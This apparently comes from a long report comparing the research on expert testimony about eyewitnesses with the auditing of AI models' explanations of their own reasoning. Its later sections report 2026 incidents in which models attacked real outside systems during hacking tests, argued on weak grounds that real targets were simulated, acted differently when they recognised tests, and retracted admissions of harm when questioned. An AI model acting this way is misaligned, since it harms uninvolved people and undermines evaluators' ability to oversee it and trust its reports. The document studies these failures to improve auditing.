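In a follow-up with 290 students, the researchers varied who gave the guidance. Of the students who heard no expert, 57% convicted, compared with 42% when each side called an expert and 30% when the judge appointed one. The judge's expert gave the same testimony as the defence's expert, who did not significantly increase scepticism. This is the best experimental support for the fear in *Frazier*, since the same words had more effect when they seemed to come from the court.

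In that follow-up, only opposing experts produced a statistically significant gain in sensitivity, and they also produced some scepticism. But the experts were unevenly matched, because the prosecution's expert admitted that most psychologists disagreed with him. Each version of the trial also had only about 12 students.

Later results are mixed. In *How effective are the cross-examination and expert testimony safeguards?*, Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002) showed 800 mock jurors different versions of a trial. The versions varied in whether the police had chosen unsuitable people to stand beside the suspect, given biased instructions or presented the lineup in a biased way. Jurors noticed the unsuitable choices without help but hardly noticed the other two faults. Expert testimony made them more sensitive to the biased instructions, but not to the other faults.

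Jones, Bergold and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony*, tested 452 people and found that expert testimony reduced convictions whether the identification was good or bad. These jurors could already tell good lineups from bad ones without an expert, which left the expert less to improve.

In *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026), 431 people read a trial transcript. Those who read an expert's testimony became more sensitive to whether the lineup had been fair. Testimony that came before the eyewitness's evidence made readers more sceptical of both fair and unfair lineups, though the researchers had expected it to help more in that position.

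Expert testimony has more often increased scepticism than improved sensitivity. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a count of 12 experiments from before 1995, and experts increased scepticism in 10 of them. Only eight allowed a test of sensitivity, which improved in two.

### Tests with real witnesses

Researchers who use scripted trials have to assume that jurors who give more weight to a disguise or a biased lineup will be right more often, because an actor playing a witness is neither right nor wrong about who committed the crime. They can test this assumption by showing mock jurors recordings of real witnesses to a staged theft, as Helm and Chen did.

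Researchers have rarely checked whether expert guidance improves judgement. *Can Experts Help Jurors to Evaluate Eyewitness Evidence?* (2011) reviewed 24 experiments and found that only three directly measured whether experts helped jurors tell accurate identifications from mistaken ones. One of the three showed an improvement.

In an early study, Wells, Lindsay and Tousignant filmed 108 witnesses under cross-examination and divided them into groups that had been right 33%, 50% and 74% of the time. Half of the mock jurors also watched an expert for about five and a half minutes. The expert told them to consider the circumstances of the crime rather than the witness's confidence. According to Penrod and Cutler, those jurors believed fewer witnesses, but their improvement in telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones was too small to distinguish from chance.

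Martire ran four such experiments with 867 participants in total and found little evidence that expert testimony worked better than a judge's instructions. In a fifth experiment, 145 people with different levels of expertise judged the witnesses themselves, and the experts did no better than laypeople. This result supports the ban on vouching.

Helm and Chen tested two kinds of written guidance on the 487 people who watched their recordings. One was a traditional warning that an honest and convincing witness may be wrong. The other gave average accuracy figures for witnesses, about 65% when their confidence is low, 75% when it is moderate and 95% when it is high. Neither clearly improved viewers' judgements. The warning seemed to lower belief in both accurate and mistaken identifications, while the figures seemed to raise belief only in accurate ones, but these differences could be due to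 chance.

The accuracy figures did not suit the task, because each viewer saw two accurate identifications and two mistaken ones. Someone who took the figures literally would have believed even the least confident witness. The guidance did say that the averages might not apply to a particular identification, but viewers had no way to correct for this. An auditor could mislead a hospital board in the same way by reporting the average faithfulness of a model's explanations, if the board mostly reviewed disputed decisions, where unfaithful explanations might be more common.

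Direct tests can also be unfair to experts. All of Helm and Chen's witnesses had seen a thief clearly for about a minute and made their choice about five minutes later. Advice about poor light or long delays could not have helped anyone decide which of them were right. An expert who knows how conditions affect accuracy can help jurors compare a witness who had a good view with one who had a bad view, but not two witnesses who had the same view.

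### Instructions from the judge

Courts that prefer jury instructions over expert testimony assume that the instructions work. The older *Telfaire* instruction can do harm. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, describe an experiment by Greene in which the instruction made mock jurors reject strong identifications almost as often as weak ones.

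Papailiou and colleagues tested the instructions that New Jersey adopted in 2012 after *State v. Henderson*. The instructions explain how memory works and list the factors that can make an identification unreliable. The researchers showed 335 adults a murder trial lasting about 35 minutes. Depending on the version, the police had either run the photo lineup well or made several mistakes, such as having it run by an officer who knew which man was the suspect. Some participants heard the New Jersey instructions and the rest heard a short, standard set from Florida.

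The table compares conviction rates in these two experiments with those in a test of a teaching aid. In that test, Pawlenko and colleagues showed students 24 slides before they read about a murder trial. In the comparison groups, Greene's jurors heard no special instruction, while participants in the other two studies received standard instructions.

| Guidance | Weak identification: without → with | Strong identification: without → with |
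|---|---|---|
| *Telfaire* instruction | 3% → 3% | 41% → 7% |
| New Jersey instructions | 23% → 9% | 26% → 12% |
| Teaching slides | about 30% → 16% | about 30% → 55% |

The New Jersey instructions more than halved convictions and left the gap between weak and strong identifications at three percentage points. Papailiou and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The instructions took about 15 minutes to read, three times as long as the standard ones, and their length alone may have made jurors suspicious. Jurors may also have thought that a judge would not say so much about mistaken witnesses unless this witness was mistaken. The instructions also often gave no thresholds. For example, they warned about high stress without saying what counts as high. The researchers suggest that judges could leave out the lineup warnings when the police followed good practice.

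Three other experiments with these instructions also found no gain in sensitivity. In *Henderson Instructions* (Dillon, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the instructions made 468 mock jurors more sceptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the instructions did not affect verdicts either. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (Bergold, Jones and colleagues, 2021), 79 juries of five to nine people watched a trial and deliberated. The instructions did not change the jurors' votes or the juries' verdicts, although the juries convicted more often when the police had run the lineup well.

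The slides worked much better. They teach jurors to assess the police interviews, then the lineup, then the conditions during the crime, before reaching a conclusion about the witness. Students who saw them became less willing to convict on a weak identification and more willing to convict on a strong one. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that all three tests of the method found greater sensitivity to the strength of the identification. However, Wise, who invented the method, helped run tests of it, and the students in Pawlenko and colleagues' test only read a summary of a case. It is also unclear who would teach the method in a real courtroom.

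Shorter instructions have had some success when they explain what to do with one piece of evidence. In *Sensitizing jurors to eyewitness confidence using "reason-based" judicial instructions*, Garrett, Crozier and colleagues (2023) had a judge briefly explain why jurors should discount a witness's confidence in court and instead consider how confident the witness was at the lineup. In their second study, with 2,911 participants, jurors given both the instruction and the reasons became better at distinguishing witnesses who had been confident at the lineup from those who had not. In *Keep it simple*, extracts from the New Jersey instructions reduced people's reliance on confidence expressed in court, and simple directions from an expert reduced it more.

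These results suggest that an auditor should not give a fact-finder a long list of ways explanations can fail. A short direction would probably be more useful, such as telling the board to give little weight to a denial until someone has changed the patient's postcode and rerun the system. But brevity may not fully explain the better results, because Garrett and colleagues also had far more participants and asked jurors to deal with only one factor.

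### When experts change their minds

Guidance can improve judgement only if it is right, and experts have revised their advice about witnesses' confidence. The expert in the 1989 experiments told jurors that a witness's confidence says little about accuracy. In 2017 Wixted and Wells argued that this is wrong for confidence stated at a first, properly run lineup. The averages that Helm and Chen gave their viewers come from that line of research. The survey by Seale-Carlisle and colleagues reflects the change, but the realistic test with children and adults is a reason for caution.

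Supporters of the newer view also point to exonerations. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a study of 161 cases in which a witness confidently identified the wrong person in court. The witness's confidence at the first identification was recorded in 92 of these cases, and none of those witnesses had said they were confident. Uriah Courtney's accuser followed the same pattern.

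That finding cannot establish how informative early confidence is, because all of the witnesses in the study were wrong. If accurate witnesses are also often hesitant at first, hesitation is less useful to jurors than these cases suggest. Experiments with known culprits are better evidence because they include both accurate and mistaken witnesses.

The revision changes how some older experiments should be interpreted. In Papailiou and colleagues' trial, the witness stated her level of certainty when she picked a photograph. In the strong version, the officer did not know who the suspect was and told her that the culprit might not be among the eight photographs, so her certainty should have been informative. But the New Jersey instructions told jurors that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". That instruction may have contributed to the fall in convictions on strong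 evidence.

Jurors now need to be told something more complicated, which is to consider how sure the witness was at a properly run police lineup but ignore how sure the witness sounds in court. Garrett (2020), in *Judging Eyewitness Evidence*, thinks even the best instructions may confuse jurors on this point. Garrett would prefer courts to prohibit courtroom identifications and have witnesses describe only what they saw at the scene and did at the lineup, so that jurors never see a confident performance they would have to ignore.

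### What mock trials cannot show

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their answers, and most decide alone. Deciding alone could make experts look less effective than they are, because in one experiment Penrod and Cutler describe, the effect of expert testimony grew after deliberation. Bergold and colleagues let jurors deliberate, but they tested only instructions, not expert testimony.

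Mock trials are also short. In Papailiou and colleagues' study, the New Jersey instructions took up 43% of the time participants spent on the trial. In a trial lasting 25 hours, they would take up 1%. Jurors in a real trial might pay less attention to the instructions, or remember them better because they come just before the jury retires.

A verdict is an imperfect measure of whether a juror believed the witness. A juror may think a witness is probably right and still acquit because the case falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Papailiou and colleagues' experiment, only 26% of jurors convicted on the strong identification after hearing the standard instructions, so many may have believed the witness but found the rest of the case too weak. Asking mock jurors whether they believe the witness avoids this problem, but does not show what they would do in court.

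The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of guidance than for predicting how many verdicts an expert would change. They give judges good reason to doubt that a long list of warnings makes jurors more accurate. But the outcome has varied with what the expert said, who called the expert and how weak the identification was, so the experiments do not show that experts are useless.

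### Testing guidance on AI explanations

Readers of AI explanations can also become more sceptical without becoming more accurate. But in Palod and colleagues' small experiment, arguments on both sides seemed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that they accepted widened from six percentage points to 21. Opposing experts similarly helped the mock jurors in the 1989 follow-up.

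A related experiment used AI to help people judge human witnesses. According to Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, people who received no help undervalued accurate identifications that the witness had justified by citing a facial feature. The AI system helped most when it showed only its predicted probability that the witness was right. Adding a graphical explanation, or a step designed to make people think harder, made it less effective. Witnesses were confident in all the correct identifications used in the experiment, so the result may not hold for hesitant witnesses.

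Giving numbers helped in that experiment but made the expert less useful in the 1989 study, possibly because the AI system gave a figure for each witness, while the psychologist mostly gave averages that jurors had to apply to the case themselves. Likewise, an auditor might help a hospital board more by giving an estimate for each explanation than by giving one average for the model, if tests had shown the estimates to be accurate.

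To find out whether guidance helps people judge self-explanations, researchers could plant hints in the questions they give a model, as Chen and colleagues did. Running each question many times with and without the hint would give them good evidence of whether it influenced the answer. Participants would read the model's explanations and estimate the probability that the hint mattered. One group would receive no guidance, another a general warning that explanations can be unfaithful, a third the model's measured rates of true and false admissions, and a fourth practice with feedback. A fifth group could receive false rates, to test whether people defer to an auditor who is wrong.

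The explanations must differ in ways that the guidance can help with, because no guidance could help participants pick out false denials if every denial read the same and concerned the same kind of hint. Young's results suggest a better test, which would compare two kinds of hint. By Claude Sonnet 4's marking, models disclosed the influence of their own earlier answers 35.5% of the time and that of an unauthorised answer 79.4% of the time. With the other figures from the earlier invented example, an explanation that does not disclose the hint's influence lowers the probability of that influence from 30% to about 23% for an earlier answer and about 9% for an unauthorised one. Participants who used the guidance well would therefore stay more suspicious about earlier answers, while those who had merely become sceptical would raise their estimates by a similar amount for both kinds of hint.

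The researchers should also make the proportions of hints and influenced answers match the rates they give participants, to avoid the mismatch in Helm and Chen's experiment. They could let participants spend part of their payment on rerunning a question without the hint. A hospital board can often rerun a question this way too, and it may benefit more from learning when a rerun is worthwhile than from learning to guess slightly better without one.

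## Choosing the auditor and deciding what the auditor may say

An auditor can restart a model from exactly the same text as often as the budget allows, and nothing carries over from one run to the next. The hospital board can therefore rerun a question with a different postcode, which no court can do with an eyewitness. The girl in Uriah Courtney's case saw her attacker once, and every later photograph, interview and hearing could change what she remembered. Experts on eyewitnesses therefore have to reason from other people's mistakes.

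An auditor may be able to test the same AI system that made the statement, on the same case. This weakens the best reason for limiting experts to general testimony, which is that they cannot tell which witnesses are wrong.

### How specific an auditor can be

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor runs the board's question 100 times with the patient's real postcode and 100 times with a different one. The patient comes first 90 times with the real postcode and 50 times with the other. Without her real postcode she would have come first only about 50 times, so it made the difference in at least 40 of the 90 first places. The auditor can also count how many of the 90 explanations mentioned the postcode. No psychologist could tell a jury anything so specific about an eyewitness. The closest equivalent is the oculist in Lord Pearce's example, who has tested that particular witness's eyes.

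The auditor still cannot say whether the ranking the board received was one of the 40, unless the system always gives the same answer to the same question. So auditors should follow only part of the courts' rule. They should be free to test the model on the case and report the result, which goes further than MacLin went in *Kepner*, but they should not certify that a particular explanation is true. This is an inference from what the tests can measure, and no court has made such a rule for auditors.

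The courts' other argument, that judging credibility is the jury's job, is weaker outside a courtroom. A hospital board can leave a judgement to an auditor, although it will still have to answer to the patient.

### What can spoil a rerun

An auditor's figures apply to the version of the model the auditor tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has worked with Anthropic to test snapshots of two models before their release, but a developer can keep training a model after taking a snapshot. Versions with similar names can behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight recent models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack outsiders with no part in the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1,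 did so in 0.3%.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and it is hard to know how often it does recognise one. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that answer 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so 45% could be too high, but counting only unprompted remarks would probably give too low a figure. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it received were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not be confident of the conclusions and left it out of their main analysis of the incident described below.

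Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to pass the tests an auditor uses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses this under "contamination or 'Goodharting'". The second term refers to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the warning that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. This matters here because, in the training experiments described earlier, a model that had learned to disclose one kind of influence did not always disclose another. An auditor should therefore keep some tests secret and replace them once the developer has seen them.

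Reruns are least exact when a model has been acting in the outside world. An auditor cannot safely let it repeat an attack, so another model has to simulate the replies of real websites. The hospital board's case avoids this problem because everything the system used is in the patient's record.

### What the models said they believed

The conclusions of several investigations in 2026 depended on whether investigators believed models' accounts of themselves. Claude models had attacked real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills, and had often written in their reasoning that those systems were simulated. If the models believed this, the main fault lay in how people had set up the tests, but if they did not, or believed it only because it was convenient, something was wrong with the models.

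In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of the simulation. The AI Security Institute was more cautious when it disclosed an incident in its own testing five days later. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

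In September, Anthropic withdrew its July conclusion in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the terms courts use, Anthropic had vouched for Claude in the July report by telling the public that Claude's consistent account was true.

The September investigators read the models' reasoning, interrupted copies of the runs to ask questions, edited the record and reran the models, and used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. They list a weakness for each method: the written reasoning is incomplete, answers change with the wording of the question, an edited record is not quite the original situation, and the tools can produce false descriptions. Anthropic says it nevertheless trusts the reasoning and the answers most, because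 researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Such experience is a weak ground for trust, since long experience had not improved American judges' knowledge of eyewitnesses, and familiarity with traces did not help the participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment. The findings that overturned the July conclusion came mostly from comparing what Mythos 5 wrote with something else.

The investigators showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The fresh copies read 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1% during the incident. Anthropic attributes the gap to bias. Some of it may have been reasonable, though, because the instructions for the exercise had said there was no internet access. Trusting that false instruction could have led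 Mythos 5 to misread much of the evidence without any motive to do so.

The reruns are harder to dismiss. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the target was simulated, then weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. At one decision point, adding evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The belief therefore probably did not control the model's conduct. But when a line in the record stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated target instead.

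### Asking the model

The September investigation also shows how much a model's answers depend on the questioner. Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might cause real harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

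Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, seemed more candid, but it was answering a leading question, like a witness asked "You couldn't really see him, could you?" When the investigators asked whether its reasoning had been biased, they told it that it treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. It conceded at least part of the point in every answer, but models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. The investigators could have checked for this by accusing other copies of the opposite bias. If those copies had conceded too, the original concessions would not have been evidence of bias.

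The timing of the question also matters. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary instead of the full record. The rate at which Mythos 5 admitted possible harm had fallen almost to zero before one of these summaries and jumped to about 40% after it. In the Institute's incident, the summary called real people "personas", so the model's later statements were partly based on its own earlier mistake. Witnesses who retell a story many times have a similar problem, but an auditor can go back and question the model at every stage.

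Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave the least certain evidence. In 44 of the 234 places where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated (19%), one tool produced text suggesting that they were real. Anthropic calls such results inconclusive on their own, which is fair because the tool is known to make things up. Its false-alarm rate needs to be measured before its account is used in place of the model's, since otherwise one untested account would replace another.

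### The outside body's investigation

Järviniemi and colleagues at the AI Security Institute investigated the incident in its tests, which also involved Mythos 5. They took the record from just before the model attacked a stranger's software project and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Some copies of the model then continued the task in a simulation, and others answered questions about it.

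After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

The answers came from different copies of the model than the attacks did, and the attacking copies may never have considered the question, so the mismatch need not be hypocrisy. Depending on the model tested, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An answer to a direct question can therefore be a fresh judgement instead of a report of what the model was thinking while it worked. Self-explanations have the same weakness compared with reasoning traces. Because of it, a supervisor cannot predict what a model will do on a long task from what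 it says when asked.

The result also depended on what the researchers asked. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion a reasoner wants affects how it reads the evidence. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. All the invalid arguments supported the view that he was simulated, and therefore supported continuing.

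That pattern is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. The maintainer was real, so good arguments were available only for that conclusion. A fairer test would include cases where the target really was simulated, to see whether models then gave equally bad arguments for the inconvenient answer, that it was real. Two other findings are more telling. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

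Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their main difficulty was relying heavily on reasoning traces and answers from the models under investigation, with no clear way to verify them. But they say they could not have understood the incident at all without the traces. A rule that excluded every self-explanation would have deprived them of their best leads.

### Where the developer and the outside body disagree

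The two organisations largely agree about Mythos 5. In its September investigation of other incidents, Anthropic also found biased reasoning and called the model's actions misaligned. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), published on the same day as the Institute's findings, acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of the Institute's 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A developer has little to gain from saying this about its own product, and courts treat statements against the speaker's interest as more trustworthy for similar reasons.

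The agreement between UK AISI and Anthropic counts for less than two separate findings would. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but according to the full report the two groups worked closely together and discussed their findings. Judges have the same worry about eyewitnesses who have talked to each other.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and Järviniemi and colleagues disagree about why newer models behave better. In September Anthropic suggested that changes in training had reduced biased reasoning, and found that more training in good conduct lowered it on a held-out test. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models also recognise tests of their conduct much more often, so the improvement may last only while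 the models think someone is checking.

Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic has an interest in the more flattering one, but it also has evidence about training that the Institute could not examine. An auditor with access to a model's internal activity could try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether the model still behaved well, much as researchers suppressed Gemma 3 27B's refusals to see what it could detect. Until someone settles the question, an auditor should not tell a fact-finder that the newer models' accounts deserve more trust merely because they misbehaved less in tests.

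### Independence and access

The table compares the positions of the two investigators. Anthropic's column describes its September investigation.

| | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the result | Makes and sells the models | Ran the test in which its incident happened |
| Evidence it used | Reasoning, answers, reruns and internal activity | Reasoning, answers and reruns |
| Training | Searched its own records and found no single cause | Had no detailed information |
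| Newer models | Credits changes in training | Thinks they may be recognising tests |

Both investigators had a stake in the findings. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the Institute deliberately gave the models access to the open internet. Finding the model at fault could therefore draw attention away from how the Institute ran its tests. Järviniemi and colleagues partly address this concern by saying that secure test environments are essential whatever the model does.

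Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. In the 1989 experiments, the prosecutor cross-examined the psychologist about his fee, and a board could reasonably ask an auditor about its fee too. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can avoid auditors who have criticized it harshly before. A publicly funded body does not need the developer's fee, but it may still need the developer's cooperation to see a model's full reasoning, and the developer could be less willing to cooperate with a harsh critic.

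An auditor with complete independence but no access would be in no better position than an ordinary user. Some problems become known only if the developer looks for and reports them. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Mythos Preview. An outsider who could not inspect those processes could not have discovered the errors or judged how much they mattered.

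The agreement between Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, is a useful model. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks necessary, but an auditor would be safer with a right to that time.

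Auditors also need to be able to publish what they read. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report, unlike METR's, contained "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". Readers who cannot see the model's reasoning have to take the developer's interpretation of it on trust. Anthropic released the full transcript of its Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can dispute the company's conclusions.

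An auditor's tools can compromise its independence even when its staff are independent. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was itself under test, to run their simulations and classify all the models' responses. There is no sign that this favoured Opus 5, but Young's experiment showed how much a disclosure rate can depend on who marks the traces. An auditor could have people and another company's model mark a sample again, and report how often they disagreed.

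### One auditor or two

A regulator could appoint a single auditor, or the developer and its critics could each bring one. The mock-jury experiments give little guidance. Opposing experts helped jurors tell good identifications from bad ones in one small study, while the same testimony affected verdicts more when the judge had appointed the expert. People might similarly trust an official auditor more than the evidence deserved, and a mistake in the official report would then do more damage.

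The dispute about newer models shows how a second opinion can help. A fact-finder who read only Anthropic's account might have accepted the improvement as real, and one who read only the Institute's might not have known that there was any evidence about training. But two auditors are not much use if neither can see the information that would settle their disagreement.

The best arrangement for a serious case is probably one auditor with full access, a written reply from the developer, and a second team that receives the raw results and can score them again. A hospital could not afford this for every disputed ranking. It could ask its supplier for earlier test results and make it a condition of purchase that the hospital can change a record and run the system again.

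### What the law requires

Audit law has begun to cover AI developers but hardly covers AI systems' explanations of their own reasoning. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits begin in 2028 and examine the developer, so an auditor will probably look at a model's self-explanations only if the developer relies on them for safety. If a company says it catches misbehaviour by reading its models' reasoning, the auditor has good reason to ask how often that reasoning omits something important.

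The EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts for this and can demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts would be more like an expert appointed by a judge than one hired by a party. They could test whether a model's account of its own reasoning is accurate if that bore on a serious risk, but the Act does not require this.

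Article 86 is closer to the hospital board's problem. It lets people obtain an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for emergency triage. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might be tempted to copy out the system's own account, which would give the patient a fluent explanation that the hospital or anyone else may not have checked for faithfulness.

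Neither law appears to set a standard for how accurately a model must describe its reasons. For now, a fact-finder who wants that information has to ask for it.

### What the auditor's statement should contain

Long lists of warnings tended to make mock jurors more sceptical without making them more accurate, so the statement should be short. It needs to contain:

- The exact version of the model, its settings, and whether the auditor tested the released system or an earlier snapshot.
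- The design of the test: what the auditor changed, how many times each question ran, how the auditor worded any questions to the model, and who marked the answers. This is also the place to disclose who paid and what the auditor could not see.
- Both error rates, for omitted influences and for false admissions, with the number of cases behind each. A rate of zero needs particular care. If a model makes no false admissions in 100 trials, its true rate could still be about 3%.
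- The conditions under which explanations failed most often, and any relevant conditions the auditor did not test. Signs that the model recognised the test belong here.
- The date of the test, and the changes to the system that would make the results out of date.

For the hospital board, a statement with invented figures might read as follows:

> In November 2026 we tested version 3.2 of the ranking system, with the hospital's settings, on 2,000 past cases. We changed only each patient's postcode, and ran each version of the record 20 times. The postcode affected the ranking in 400 cases. The system's explanation mentioned it in 80 of those (20%), and in 16 of the other 1,600 (1%). We did not test the effect of age or sex. The hospital paid for this work, and the supplier did not give us access to its training data. These results will not apply after the next update.

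The board could work out that, before anyone reads the explanation, there is a one in five chance that the postcode affected the ranking. If the explanation does not mention the postcode, the chance is still about one in six (320 of 1,904 cases), so the board should change the postcode and run the system again.
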